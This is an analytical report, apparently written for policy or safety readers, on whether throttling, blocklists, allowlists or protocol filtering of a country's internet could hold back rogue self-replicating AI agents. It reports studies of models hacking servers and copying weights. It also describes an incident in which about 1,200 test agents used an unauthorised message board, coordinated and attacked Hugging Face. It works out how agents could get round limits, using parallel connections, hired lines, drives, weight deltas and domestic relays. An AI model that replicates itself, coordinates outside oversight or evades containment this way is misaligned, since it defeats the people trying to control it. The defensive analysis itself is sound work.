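# Slowing or filtering a country's internet traffic instead of cutting it off, as a way to limit rogue AI agents

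## How a country's internet traffic can be cut, slowed or filtered

Rogue AI agents are AI systems that act, and may copy themselves, without the authorisation of any responsible operator. If such agents ran on computers in a state that would not shut them down, other states might consider limiting that state's connections to the rest of the internet, so that the agents could not easily spread, earn money or direct copies of themselves elsewhere. A full cutoff stops almost all traffic across the border, and with it residents' banking, news and family calls. Milder measures slow the traffic or let only some of it through. Governments have used these milder measures for years, mostly to control what their own citizens can read and say. It is an open question whether they would achieve some of what a full cutoff would against AI agents. Iran and Russia offer the fullest recent evidence, but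 both restrict their own networks, whereas in this scenario outsiders would be restricting another state's.

### How far AI agents can copy themselves

The scenario is hypothetical, though researchers have tested several parts of it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica needs the model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model), the agent's own program code, and the software that runs both.

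The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks the skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as passing a financial service's identity check or buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tasks in the institute's RepliBench benchmark, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy on a new machine and keep it running there. The institute thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate. It ran the tests in a sealed environment and simulated outside services where possible. It infers that a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might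 still fail to combine them.

A newer paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models could string these steps together by having them break into a server, copy a set of weights and the supporting software onto it, and start the copy. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Both copied another model's weights because neither can access its own. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, copied itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it spread unaided through a chain of machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes.

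The targets were easy because each had one deliberate weakness and none of the usual defences, and the prompt named the machine to attack. The experiment is good evidence that models can now chain the steps together, but it shows little about how well they would do against defended servers.

The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also raised a doubt about size, since moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues, whose largest model took up about 119 gigabytes, agree that such transfers leave traces but point out that they are routine wherever people work with AI models. Slowing traffic at a country's border would hamper the transfer of an agent's weights more than that of its other parts, but from the outside this transfer can look like ordinary work with AI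 models.

The weights files that rogue AI agents need to copy may also shrink. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported Anthropic's experiments with cheap connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) got itself or another model running on 8 of the 9 hardware types tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters managed many individual steps of replication but made mistakes over the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, though a replicator of this kind might need days to double its numbers.

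The warning that AI could soon copy itself across home devices extrapolates from a test that was made easier for the AI. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the researchers had removed some security steps, and Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that they have not shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. If agents did run on such devices, a restriction would have to cover ordinary home connections, because a filter aimed at a country's data centres would miss them.

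### Where each measure acts

Five measures recur in what follows, and operators often combine them.

| Measure | What the operator does | Where it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Full cutoff | Stops practically all traffic between a country and the rest of the internet | Route announcements, international gateway |
| Throttling | Deliberately limits the speed of traffic without blocking it | International gateway, user's provider, the service |
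| Blocklist | Lets everything through except what is on a list | International gateway, user's provider, the service |
| Allowlist | Blocks everything except listed services, addresses or users | International gateway, user's provider, the service |
| Protocol filtering | Lets through only some technical kinds of traffic, such as ordinary web traffic, and drops the rest | International gateway, user's provider |

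To see where these methods act, suppose a user inside the country opens a web page on a server abroad. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) lists eight points at which somebody could stop such a request. Some are at the user's machine or the server, some are in the networks between them, and one is in the domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. If the request gets through, the server sends its answer in packets of perhaps 1,500 bytes, each carrying the user's address.

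Routers can forward a packet only if they have a route to its destination. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. If a country's networks withdraw their announcements, or their neighbours stop accepting them, routers abroad have no route to those addresses and discard packets sent there. This method is crude because it works on whole blocks of addresses, in practice 256 or more under IPv4, the older and still common address system, and cannot let a bank transfer through while stopping a video.

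If the route exists, the packet arrives at the international gateway, the operator and equipment through which the country's traffic enters and leaves. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) calls filtering at this boundary "perimeter filtering". The simplest equipment checks the packet's source and destination addresses, its protocol, and its port, a number that indicates the type of service. Port 25, for instance, is conventionally used for mail between servers. Deep packet inspection also reads the contents or visible labels of traffic to decide how to treat it. This takes more processing, so censors often work in two stages, according to the survey. They check many packets quickly, then analyze the few that look interesting more closely.

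A gateway operator can also impose a full cutoff by leaving the route announcements in place and dropping packets as they arrive. Routing tables abroad then show no sign of the cutoff.

The next point of control is the user's own provider, which may be a mobile operator, a home broadband company or, for an agent on a rented server, a hosting firm. The provider's equipment can distinguish between subscribers, so a rule can apply only to mobile phones in a single province. The drawback is that enforcement varies between providers. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) cites research on India, where providers used different techniques to carry out legal blocking orders, with different results for their customers.

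Finally, a website or other service can itself refuse or slow requests from a country's addresses, without cooperation from the networks in between. Barnes and colleagues observe that whoever wants to block something typically controls only one or two of the places where it could be blocked. A government restricting its own country can usually give orders to both the gateway's operator and the internet providers. Outsiders control only the routes that their own networks accept and the services that they host, and would have to persuade or compel others to do the rest.

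At any of these places, a filter can use a blocklist, which stops only the traffic listed, or an allowlist, which stops everything except the traffic listed. A server that an agent has just rented won't be on either list, so only an allowlist would stop its traffic. An allowlist also stops every harmless service missing from the list, which is why operators have usually kept it for narrow settings such as the login page of a hotel's wireless network.

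### The name on an encrypted connection

Most web traffic is encrypted, which limits what deep packet inspection can read. Encryption hides the exact page a user requests, so a filter has two options, as Barnes and colleagues explain. It can rely on the information that remains visible, or it can intercept and decrypt the connection using a certificate that the user's device has been set up to trust. The second option is hard to impose on a whole population, and harder still on an agent that controls its own software.

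Filtering by address alone is imprecise, because one address may serve hundreds of unrelated websites. Operators can also filter by site name. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the server needs the site's name to present the right certificate. The browser therefore includes the name in its first message, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), which it usually sends unencrypted. Inspection equipment reads the name, checks it against a list, and then drops, slows or passes the connection. This lets an operator throttle one social network without slowing other sites at the same address.

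A filter that relies on this label can be fooled because the sender writes it. Ordinary browsers write it truthfully because the connection would otherwise fail, but someone who controls the machines at both ends doesn't have to. A newer technique, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name when both browser and server support it. If the name is missing or implausible, a filter can use the destination address instead or simply block the connection, but either choice breaks more innocent connections. Wendzel and colleagues call this error overblocking, and they call the failure to block intended targets underblocking. An operator can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but can rarely eliminate both.

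### Two ways to slow traffic

Once equipment has picked out the traffic to slow, it can throttle that traffic by policing or shaping. A policer drops packets that arrive above a set rate, while a shaper queues them and releases them at that rate.

Many policers use a token bucket, a counter that fills at a steady rate of *r* bytes per second up to a maximum of *b* bytes. Each packet that passes lowers the counter by the packet's size. If the counter is lower than the packet's size, the equipment drops the packet. Over any period of *t* seconds, at most *b* + *rt* bytes can pass. With a limit of 1 Mbit/s (125,000 bytes per second) and a full bucket of 100,000 bytes, a message of 50,000 bytes passes at the line's normal speed. A file of 100 megabytes needs more than 13 minutes, against 8 seconds on an unrestricted line of 100 Mbit/s. In practice it will probably take longer, because the sender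 must resend the dropped packets, and most senders also treat lost packets as a sign of congestion and slow down further.

Shaping gives a smoother result than policing because it holds excess packets in a queue and drops them only when the queue is full. Holding one second of traffic from a 100 Gbit/s link takes 12.5 gigabytes of memory, which gives an operator slowing a whole country's traffic a reason to prefer policing. Wendzel and colleagues also describe cruder degradation, in which a censor adds delay or packet loss to selected connections without necessarily fixing a rate.

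The effect of a speed limit depends on whether it applies to each connection, each subscriber or the whole country. If the limit is 1 Mbit/s per connection, a program that opens fifty connections gets 50 Mbit/s. If it is 1 Mbit/s per subscriber, the fifty connections share that 1 Mbit/s. If the operator limits the whole country's link to 10 Gbit/s while ten million people are trying to use it, an equal share is 1 kbit/s each, though the actual shares may be unequal. Residual capacity, the data rate still usable after a restriction, therefore has to be calculated separately for one user and for the country.

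Throttling is also more politically attractive than blocking. Zhang and Sastry class it among "soft" measures, which resemble ordinary network trouble and are hard to detect, whereas users notice a "hard" block at once and tend to react angrily. An overloaded mobile mast or a damaged cable might also slow a connection, so researchers who want to show that throttling is deliberate have to compare the speed of targeted and untargeted traffic on the same line.

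### Reachable addresses and traffic volume

News reports often sum up a restriction in one percentage, such as "connectivity at 5% of normal", which can come from either of two quite different measurements.

One measure is reachability, the share of a country's addresses that respond to test packets. Monitoring software sends small packets to a large sample of addresses and counts the replies. The other measure is traffic volume. A company that delivers many websites counts the requests or bytes it exchanges with the country and compares the total with that of an ordinary week.

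Reachability and traffic volume do not always fall together. Under heavy throttling, nearly every address may still respond to test packets, which are tiny, while traffic volume collapses because people give up on pages that will not load. Protocol filtering can do the reverse by dropping the test packets and leaving the web working. A restriction on mobile phones may barely affect measured reachability, because mobile operators often put many subscribers behind one shared address that does not respond to tests even when service is normal.

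Neither traffic volume nor reachability measures how much capacity remains. Volume measures what people used, so it falls every night without any restriction, and also when users go elsewhere. Reachability counts a home router and a data centre's main connection as one address each. If 99% of a country's addresses have stopped responding, but one that still responds belongs to a data centre with an open 10 Gbit/s line, that line alone can carry about 108 terabytes a day.

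## How much data agents need to coordinate and to make payments

A speed limit hampers agents only if they need more data per second than it allows. In 2021, Russia slowed Twitter's traffic to about 140 kbit/s, which is a useful benchmark. A connection at that speed carries 17,500 bytes per second, or 63 MB an hour. Web pages load painfully slowly at that rate, but agents that exchange text need far less data.

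### What 1,200 agents wrote to each other

The best evidence on how much agents exchange when they coordinate comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks and had meant to isolate them from one another, but many began using a shared message board without permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. The agents used it to hand out assignments and share tools, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

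Wijk and colleagues report how many messages and files the agents exchanged but not their total size, which can be roughly estimated from the printed samples. The agents sent about 63,000 text messages, and the printed ones run from about 50 to 250 characters. Assuming 200 bytes each, the messages come to 13 MB. The agents also shared 5,161 files, which they cut into 972,978 pieces. The printed pieces are about 210 characters long, so the files come to about 204 MB. The total is therefore roughly 217 MB, nearly all of it files. A single 140 kbit/s line could carry that in about three and a half hours, but the agents took five days. Averaged over those five days, 1,200 agents together wrote about 4 kbit/s.

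This figure could be several times too low. If every piece travelled as a separate request with a kilobyte of technical headers, the total would be about 1.25 GB and the average 23 kbit/s. Activity also peaked on 11 July, so the busiest hours needed more than the average. On the other hand, nobody was throttling the agents, so they had little reason to send less data. They encoded their files as text, which makes a file about a third larger. An ordinary file transfer would have avoided that increase and most of the headers.

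Reading took more data than writing. Less than a day after the first message, the list of entries on the board had reached 14 MB. Downloading it once at 140 kbit/s would take 13 minutes. If 1,200 agents shared the line, it would take 11 days for each of them to download it once. The long list was a nuisance even without a throttle, and some agents set up mailboxes so that others could leave messages for them in a shorter list. One mailbox collected 124 entries, perhaps 25 kB, which would take less than two seconds to download at 140 kbit/s. By 13 July the agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

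Throttling traffic at the border would have made the long list unusable and pushed the agents towards mailboxes sooner. It would not have slowed traffic inside the country, so one agent could have fetched each new message from abroad and passed it to the others locally. The 217 MB would then have crossed the border once instead of 1,200 times.

Agents can coordinate with even smaller messages. *GenCoord* (2026) measured the text passed between two cooperating agents, each of which had information that the other lacked. They exchanged 914 bytes per task on average in free dialogue, and 113 bytes when they used a short fixed format. Even at 1 kbit/s, a user's equal share of a badly throttled national link, sending the dialogue would take about seven seconds and sending the short-format messages about one second. Throttling alone is therefore unlikely to stop agents from coordinating by text.

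### Agents that call a model abroad

This leaves out the text an agent exchanges with its own model. An agent is a program that sends text to a model, carries out the action in the reply and sends back the result. That text never reaches the border if the model runs on the same machine or elsewhere in the country. If the model runs on a server abroad, all of the text crosses the border, usually many times.

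The repetition arises because the model's server typically starts each request afresh, so the agent's program resends the conversation so far. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) gives the length of the request in turn *N* as

*L*ₙ = *S*ₙ + *H*ₙ + *p*ₙ

Here *S* is the standing instructions, *p* is the new input, and *H* is the history of all earlier inputs and replies. If each turn adds about *a* bytes to the history, the history sent over *N* turns totals roughly *aN*²/2 bytes. A session with ten times as many turns resends about a hundred times as much history.

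Coding agents send large requests. Their length is usually measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about four characters of English. *TokTier* (2026) analysed 153,951 calls and found a median conversation length of 86,000 tokens for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 123,000 for Claude Code, Anthropic's. The median call added only about 1,400 characters of new text. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) reports an average of 82,061 tokens of input and 88 of output. Every call in its data also included about 24,500 bytes describing seven tools that the agents almost never used. Sending those descriptions alone would take 1.4 seconds at 140 kbit/s.

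A request of 100,000 tokens is therefore ordinary for this kind of work. It is about 400 kB, which takes 23 seconds to send at 140 kbit/s. In *TraceLab* (2026), an average session had more than 9 user requests of around 8 steps each. If each of those 72 steps resent 400 kB, the session would upload 29 MB, which would take 27 minutes at 140 kbit/s and a little over two seconds at 100 Mbit/s. A programmer waiting for the answer would give up, but an agent working unattended could carry on, though much more slowly.

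A large group of agents sharing one limit would be slowed much more. Wijk and colleagues describe many of the July agents' transcripts as millions of tokens long. If each agent had produced one million tokens, or 4 MB, and had needed a model abroad, it would have uploaded about 40 MB, because agents in *TokTier*'s traces of individual calls sent about ten times as much text as was new. That upload would take 38 minutes if each agent had its own 140 kbit/s. If all 1,200 agents shared one 140 kbit/s line, they would need about a month, whereas the message board would have needed only hours. A cap on a data centre's whole connection would therefore seriously hinder agents that use remote models, while a cap on each connection would mostly delay them.

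Agents could avoid much of this load by sending only the 1,400 new characters, which takes less than a tenth of a second. This works only if a server abroad has stored the rest of the conversation. Some model providers store conversations for their customers, and an intermediary server could do the same. Caching is more common but does not help here, because a cache can save computation on the model's server while the client still sends all the bytes (*Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, 2026).

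Limits on downloads matter too. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* discusses measurements of agents that received about twice as much data as they sent. By contrast, a coding agent that uploads a long conversation and gets back a sentence sends far more than it receives. An agent that fetches web pages or software needs download speed even if its model runs locally.

If an agent uses a model hosted abroad, the model's provider can also stop it by closing its account or refusing requests from the country's IP addresses. Either would limit the agent more than slowing its connection by any amount.

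### Delay and packet loss

An operator who adds delay or packet loss instead of setting a rate still slows the connection. A standard approximation for TCP, the protocol that most web traffic has long used, puts the highest achievable rate at

rate ≈ 1.22 × *M* / (*T* × √*q*)

where *M* is the data in one packet, *T* the time for a packet to reach the other end and an answer to return, and *q* the share of packets lost. With 1,460 bytes per packet, a round trip of 0.1 seconds and 1% loss, a connection gets about 1.4 Mbit/s. With a round trip of 0.3 seconds and 10% loss, the formula gives 150 kbit/s, close to the Russian throttle. The true rate would be lower, because at such high loss the sender also spends time waiting before it tries again.

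Packet loss has little effect on short messages between agents. Each fits in one packet, so at 10% loss nine out of ten arrive the first time, and the sender repeats the others, typically within a second or so. Delay is more disruptive, because opening an encrypted connection and getting a first answer often takes three round trips, or six seconds if each takes two. Agents can avoid most of that by keeping a connection open. Delay would matter most where agents have to react to each other quickly. In the July incident, for example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. A delay of a few seconds would leave time to object, but a one-minute interruption would not.

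Calls to a remote model are more exposed to packet loss. A 400 kB request takes about 275 packets. At 10% loss, about 27 of them would go missing, and each loss can make the sender slow down. Delay adds less time. An extra two seconds on each of 72 steps adds about two and a half minutes to the 27 minutes spent sending data at 140 kbit/s.

The formula describes older methods of responding to packet loss. Some newer methods slow down much less, and an agent that controls its own machine can choose one for whatever it uploads. A fixed speed cap is harder to get around because it applies however the sender behaves, so it is probably the better tool for an operator who wants to slow agents in particular.

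### The size of a payment

Agents need to pay for the servers they rent and the services they buy, but payments take very little data. A typical Bitcoin transaction is about 250 bytes, which takes about a hundredth of a second to send at 140 kbit/s and two seconds at 1 kbit/s. Payment instructions to a bank or card company usually take a few kilobytes once the connection is open.

Checking that a payment has arrived can take more data, depending on how much the recipient wants to verify. Bitcoin groups transactions into blocks, on average one every ten minutes, each with an 80-byte header. A light client downloads the headers and asks another computer for a short proof that a given transaction is in a block. New headers add up to less than 12 kB a day. The full set since 2009 is just under 80 MB, which takes about an hour and a quarter to download at 140 kbit/s.

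A full node checks every transaction itself. Recent blocks average about 1.5 to 2 MB, so it has to download around 240 MB a day, or about 22 kbit/s continuously. A new node must first download the complete record, which exceeds 700 GB and would take well over a year at 140 kbit/s. An agent has little reason to run a full node just to make payments, because a light client or an account at an exchange is enough.

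### Whether anyone will take the money

A payment works only if the recipient is reachable and willing to accept it. To rent a server abroad, an agent might have to convert cryptocurrency at an exchange, pass an identity check and find a cloud provider that accepts customers from that country. If any of these steps fails, a faster connection doesn't help. Iran's two nationwide shutdowns in 2026 give some idea of whether connection speed or finding such a recipient is the bigger constraint.

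Most of the figures come from companies that trace cryptocurrency transactions. Chainalysis' *Crypto Sanctions* (2026) reports that the volume of state-driven sanctions evasion rose 694% in 2025, with Russia and Iran prominent. The company sells tracing and compliance software to exchanges, banks and police forces, so it gains if customers think evasion is a large and growing problem. Its rivals Elliptic and TRM Labs have the same interest. All three must judge which addresses belong to Iranians, and outsiders can rarely check those judgements.

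Iran's crypto market depends heavily on a few companies. Chainalysis estimated that Iran's crypto economy handled more than $7.78 billion in 2025, according to Bitcoin Magazine. The magazine reported separately that Nobitex, the largest exchange, processed $7.2 billion that year and serves more than 11 million users. The two totals may not be comparable, but if they are even roughly right, one company's decisions affect most of the country's crypto trade.

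Bitcoin withdrawals from Iranian exchanges rose before the shutdown that began on 8 January 2026, levelled off while it lasted and resumed once access returned. People apparently expected to lose access and moved their money early. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity was almost 90% below its usual level in the first week, so a near-total cutoff did suppress payments, at least at first.

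The second shutdown began on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The monitoring group NetBlocks put connectivity at 4% of normal. According to Infobae's *Cómo el conflicto en Irán paralizó un mercado cripto de 11.000 millones* (2026), the central bank also ordered the main exchanges to suspend trading between the toman, an Iranian currency unit, and USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. This was the main route between local money and digital dollars. The exchange Wallex halted all cryptocurrency withdrawals, and Tabdeal, another exchange, allowed them in two batches a day with delays of up to 24 hours. When trading reopened, the exchanges' order books were empty.

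TRM Labs found that transaction volume on Iranian exchanges fell by about 80% between 27 February and 1 March. In The Block's *Iran's crypto volume plunges 80% but remains structurally sound* (2026), the firm attributes the drop to the internet restrictions. This is plausible, but the effect of the restrictions is hard to separate from the effects of the central bank's order, the exchanges' own limits and the bombing, which all came at the same time. Elliptic and TRM Labs also disagree about the first day. Elliptic reported that money leaving Nobitex jumped by 700% within minutes of the first strikes, and traced much of it to exchanges abroad. TRM Labs saw no clear sign of mass capital flight, and attributed a $3 million increase in Nobitex's flows that day to the exchange moving its own reserves into offline storage.

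EconoTimes reported that Bitcoin activity was roughly 20% of its usual level near the start of Iran's internet shutdown and above 75% by the end, although internet traffic had at one point fallen below 1% of its earlier level. As restrictions eased in late May, Bitcoin activity approached twice its usual level. Cloudflare (2026), which delivers websites and measures the traffic it handles, found that Iran's traffic on 26 May had returned to only 40% of its highest point that year.

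Payments thus seem to have recovered well before general traffic did, as one would expect from how little data they require. But the evidence is weak, because EconoTimes does not name the source of its transaction series or explain how it identifies Iranian activity. The series also doesn't show how many people were making the transactions. A few exchanges with a working foreign connection could account for much of the recovery, since customers could reach them over Iran's domestic network. An agent might then have been able to pay through such an exchange if it had an account there or could persuade the exchange to open one.

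Governments can also deter counterparties from dealing with an agent without touching the network. The United States has sanctioned Nobitex, and Zarghami reports in *US Sanctions On Iran's Largest Cryptocurrency Platform Could Hurt Ordinary Iranians* that experts are concerned about the effect on residents and businesses. A foreign exchange that complies with the sanctions has to refuse transfers from Nobitex, however fast the connection is. Chainalysis reports that evasion has grown, which suggests that sanctions don't block every payment, but an agent would still have to find someone willing to break them.

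Throttling would hardly affect payments, because agents could still reach the exchanges and cloud providers they deal with. A blocklist could cut off known exchanges and cloud providers but would miss new ones. An allowlist could block more foreign payments, though it may still allow domestic ones, as Russia's does by including banks. An agent that rents a server from a company in its own country can pay without sending anything across the border.

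The calculated rates in this table exclude headers and connection setup. For continuous activities, the minimum is the average rate an agent needs to keep up. For single messages and payments, it is the rate needed to finish within a few seconds.

| Activity | Data | Time at 140 kbit/s | Minimum usable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text message between agents | 200 bytes | 0.01 seconds | Under 1 kbit/s |
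| Everything the July 2026 agents wrote in five days | About 217 MB | 3.4 hours | 4 kbit/s for the whole group |
| One call a minute to a model abroad, resending the conversation | 400 kB per call | 23 seconds per call | 53 kbit/s |
| One call a minute to a model abroad, sending only new text | 1.4 kB per call | 0.1 seconds per call | Under 1 kbit/s |
| Sending a Bitcoin transaction | 250 bytes | 0.01 seconds | Under 1 kbit/s |
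| Keeping a Bitcoin light client up to date | 12 kB a day | 0.7 seconds | Under 1 kbit/s |
| Keeping a Bitcoin full node up to date | 240 MB a day | 3.8 hours | 22 kbit/s |

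## How long large model files take to move over a restricted link

Model weights are far larger than text messages or payments, so a slow connection should hinder agents most when they try to copy a model. Whether it does depends more on what the speed limit applies to, and whether the file has to cross the border, than on the file's size.

### From parameters to gigabytes

The size of a weights file in bytes is roughly

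*S* = *N* × *b* / 8

where *N* is the number of parameters and *b* the number of bits that store each one. Developers usually train a model at 16 bits or so and may then quantise it, which means rounding the numbers so that each needs fewer bits. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. The formula gives 2.1 TB at 16 bits, 1.05 TB at 8 bits and 525 GB at 4 bits.

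The real 4-bit file is larger than that. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) lists the 8-bit version at just over 1 TB, as expected, but the 4-bit version at about 610 GB. NVIDIA explains this using its own 550-billion-parameter model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Some layers lose too much accuracy when rounded to 4 bits, so the "4-bit" file keeps them at 8 or 16 bits. The file shrank from 1,121 GB to 352.3 GB, a factor of 3.2 instead of 4.

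Enthusiasts have compressed Mistral Large 4 further. The smallest version that Spider's Web lists takes 298 GB. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, mentions one of 233 GB and says nobody has publicly measured how much ability the compressed versions lose. The model runs on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory at about 15 tokens a second, which is slow but usable for an agent working unattended.

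Some models can't be compressed as much because their developers already release them at about 4 bits per weight. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF* gives the size of one such model as 812.7 GiB, or about 873 GB. Converting it to 8 bits would nearly double the file size without recovering any accuracy. Agents that wanted a much smaller file would have to compress the model to well below 4 bits.

Agents can't save time by sending only the part of a model that is in use at a given moment. Mistral Large 4 contains 128 specialised subnetworks, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that only four of them, plus a shared one, are used at each step. That is about 52 billion parameters. But the next step may need a different four, so the machine running the model must have the whole file.

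Much smaller models are also available. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced one with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A 27-billion-parameter model, the size of the Qwen model that copied itself from country to country, also takes up about 16 GB in a common "4-bit" format, which *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B GGUF* lists at 4.79 bits per parameter. In the same format, a 9-billion-parameter model like the one Zhou and Freeman tried on household devices would take up about 5.4 GB.

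### Transfer times

The transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the link's speed in bits per second. This calculation leaves out packet headers and resent packets, which usually add at least a few per cent.

| File | 140 kbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 GB (9 billion parameters, about 4 bits) | 3.6 days | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes | 4 seconds |
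| 16 GB (8 billion at 16 bits, or 27 billion at about 4) | 10.6 days | 1.5 days | 3.6 hours | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 298 GB (Mistral Large 4, smallest version in Spider's Web) | 197 days | 28 days | 2.8 days | 6.6 hours | 4 minutes |
| 610 GB (Mistral Large 4, 4 bits) | 403 days | 56 days | 5.6 days | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 TB (roughly Mistral Large 4, 8 bits) | 661 days | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |

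Russia slowed Twitter to 140 kbit/s. At that speed, a 1 TB model file would take almost two years to transfer, and the model would probably be out of date by the time it arrived. If small models improve as fast as Zhou and Freeman expect, agents might do better to wait for a smaller model of similar ability and send that instead.

A 16 GB file, the size of a small model, takes about a day and a half to arrive at 1 Mbit/s. That is a modest delay for agents that need days to double their numbers anyway. To hold the file up for more than a week, the operator would have to keep the agents' total speed below about 210 kbit/s, which would also make the web very slow for everyone under the same limit.

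A transfer lasting weeks will probably be interrupted, but interruptions need not delay it much. Download programs can resume where they stopped, and developers usually publish large models in many separate pieces. A slow transfer may also be less conspicuous than a fast one. At 140 kbit/s, it moves 1.5 GB in a full day, less than many people use for an hour of high-definition video.

An operator could add a monthly data allowance. At 50 GB a month, a subscriber would need 20 months to move 1 TB, however fast the line was. A 16 GB file would still fit within the first month's allowance.

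### What the limit applies to

The table assumes that a single file uses the full speed of a single link. Under a real limit, the file could move much faster or much more slowly.

A speed limit on each connection is the easiest kind to get around, because a program can fetch pieces of the file over many connections at once. With 100 connections at 140 kbit/s each, a 1 TB file takes 6.6 days instead of 661. With 1,000 connections it takes 16 hours, if the underlying line can carry 140 Mbit/s. A cap on the bytes per connection, which Russia has also used, is more of a nuisance because the program has to keep opening new connections.

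If the limit applied to each subscriber, agents would need more subscribers' lines, which they could rent, hack into or get from people willing to help. A thousand subscribers with 1 Mbit/s each could bring in 1 TB in 2.2 hours. Each would fetch 1 GB, and the agents would then combine the pieces inside the country. Gathering a thousand lines would be difficult, so a per-subscriber limit is probably the most useful of the three against a large file.

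An operator who wants to keep businesses running may exempt data centres from the speed limit or give them a higher one. That would remove much of the benefit, because data centres have most of the machines that can run a model like Mistral Large 4.

A limit on all of a country's international traffic is the hardest kind to judge from a headline figure, because transfer time depends on how users share the remaining capacity. Suppose a country normally has 1 Tbit/s of international capacity and the operator leaves 1% of it, or 10 Gbit/s. One user with all of that capacity could move a 1 TB file in about 13 minutes. If ten million users shared it equally, each would get 1 kbit/s, and the same file would take about 250 years.

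An agent's share of the capacity depends on how the equipment divides it. If nobody sets a rule, connections that compete for a full link tend to get roughly similar shares, at least when their delays are similar. If ten million other users had one connection each, a user with 1,000 connections would then get about 1 Mbit/s. At that speed, a 16 GB file would take a day and a half to move, and 1 TB would take 93 days. The operator could prevent this by giving each subscriber an equal share, but that is again a subscriber limit.

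Without such rules, the operator would have to limit the entire country's cross-border traffic to a total of 254 kbit/s to ensure that no 1 TB file could cross within a year. A limit that low would effectively be a full cutoff.

### Copies already inside the country

Agents need to bring a file across the border only once, and someone else may already have done it. According to news.at, anyone has been able to download Mistral Large 4 from Hugging Face since 29 October 2026. A restriction that began in November could not remove copies people had already made.

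It is hard to estimate how many copies of such models any one country holds. The Hugging Face listing for Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4*, a model with 119 billion parameters, shows 81,300 downloads. That figure doesn't show how many people kept the file or where they live, but it makes it likely that a sizeable country with its own AI developers has copies of the popular models.

Restrictions on AI companies' services do not change this. rgb.ir's *Mistral Large 3*, part of an Iranian guide to AI models, notes that an open model runs on the user's own hardware without an account or a list of permitted countries. The guide bases this on the licence rather than on tests from Iran, so it is evidence about whether Iranians are permitted to run the model, not how many do.

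People can also carry a model across the border on a portable drive. A drive holding 1 TB that takes 24 hours to arrive moves data as fast as a 93 Mbit/s connection, and the file never passes through network equipment. An agent would need a person to buy the drive, load it and carry or post it, which is a real obstacle, but throttling the network doesn't make it harder to overcome.

Once one copy is inside the country, further copying runs at domestic speed. Iran, for example, has kept its domestic network running while cutting off foreign traffic. At 1 Gbit/s, a 1 TB file takes 2.2 hours to copy. If every machine that has the file passes it to one other machine at a time, the number of copies doubles every 2.2 hours and passes 1,000 in less than a day. The agents would probably run out of suitable hardware first. Mistral asks for four of NVIDIA's data-centre processors to run even the 4-bit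 version, according to Lautier.

The same reasoning applies to agents trying to spread from the refuge state to other countries. If they run on an open model, they don't have to send its weights out, because a machine abroad can download them from a public site at full speed. Only the agents' own program and notes have to cross the border. If these total 5 MB, sending them takes less than five minutes at 140 kbit/s.

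Agents that had retrained an open model could often send just the changes. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves each large table of numbers in the model unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables to it. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and thin tables 16 numbers wide, the thin tables contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 numbers, or 1/128 as many as the original. If the same ratio held throughout a 16 GB model, the changes would total 125 MB and take about two hours to send at 140 kbit/s.

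Slowing traffic across the border therefore matters mainly for weights that are not already on both sides. These might be a stolen copy of a company's secret model, an open model released after the restriction began, or a version that agents have retrained so thoroughly that the changes take up as much data as the model itself. In the case of a stolen model, the long transfer times in the table could give the company and governments time to find the leak, provided the thief cannot carry the weights across on a disk or send them over an exempt connection.

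### Training one model on both sides of the border

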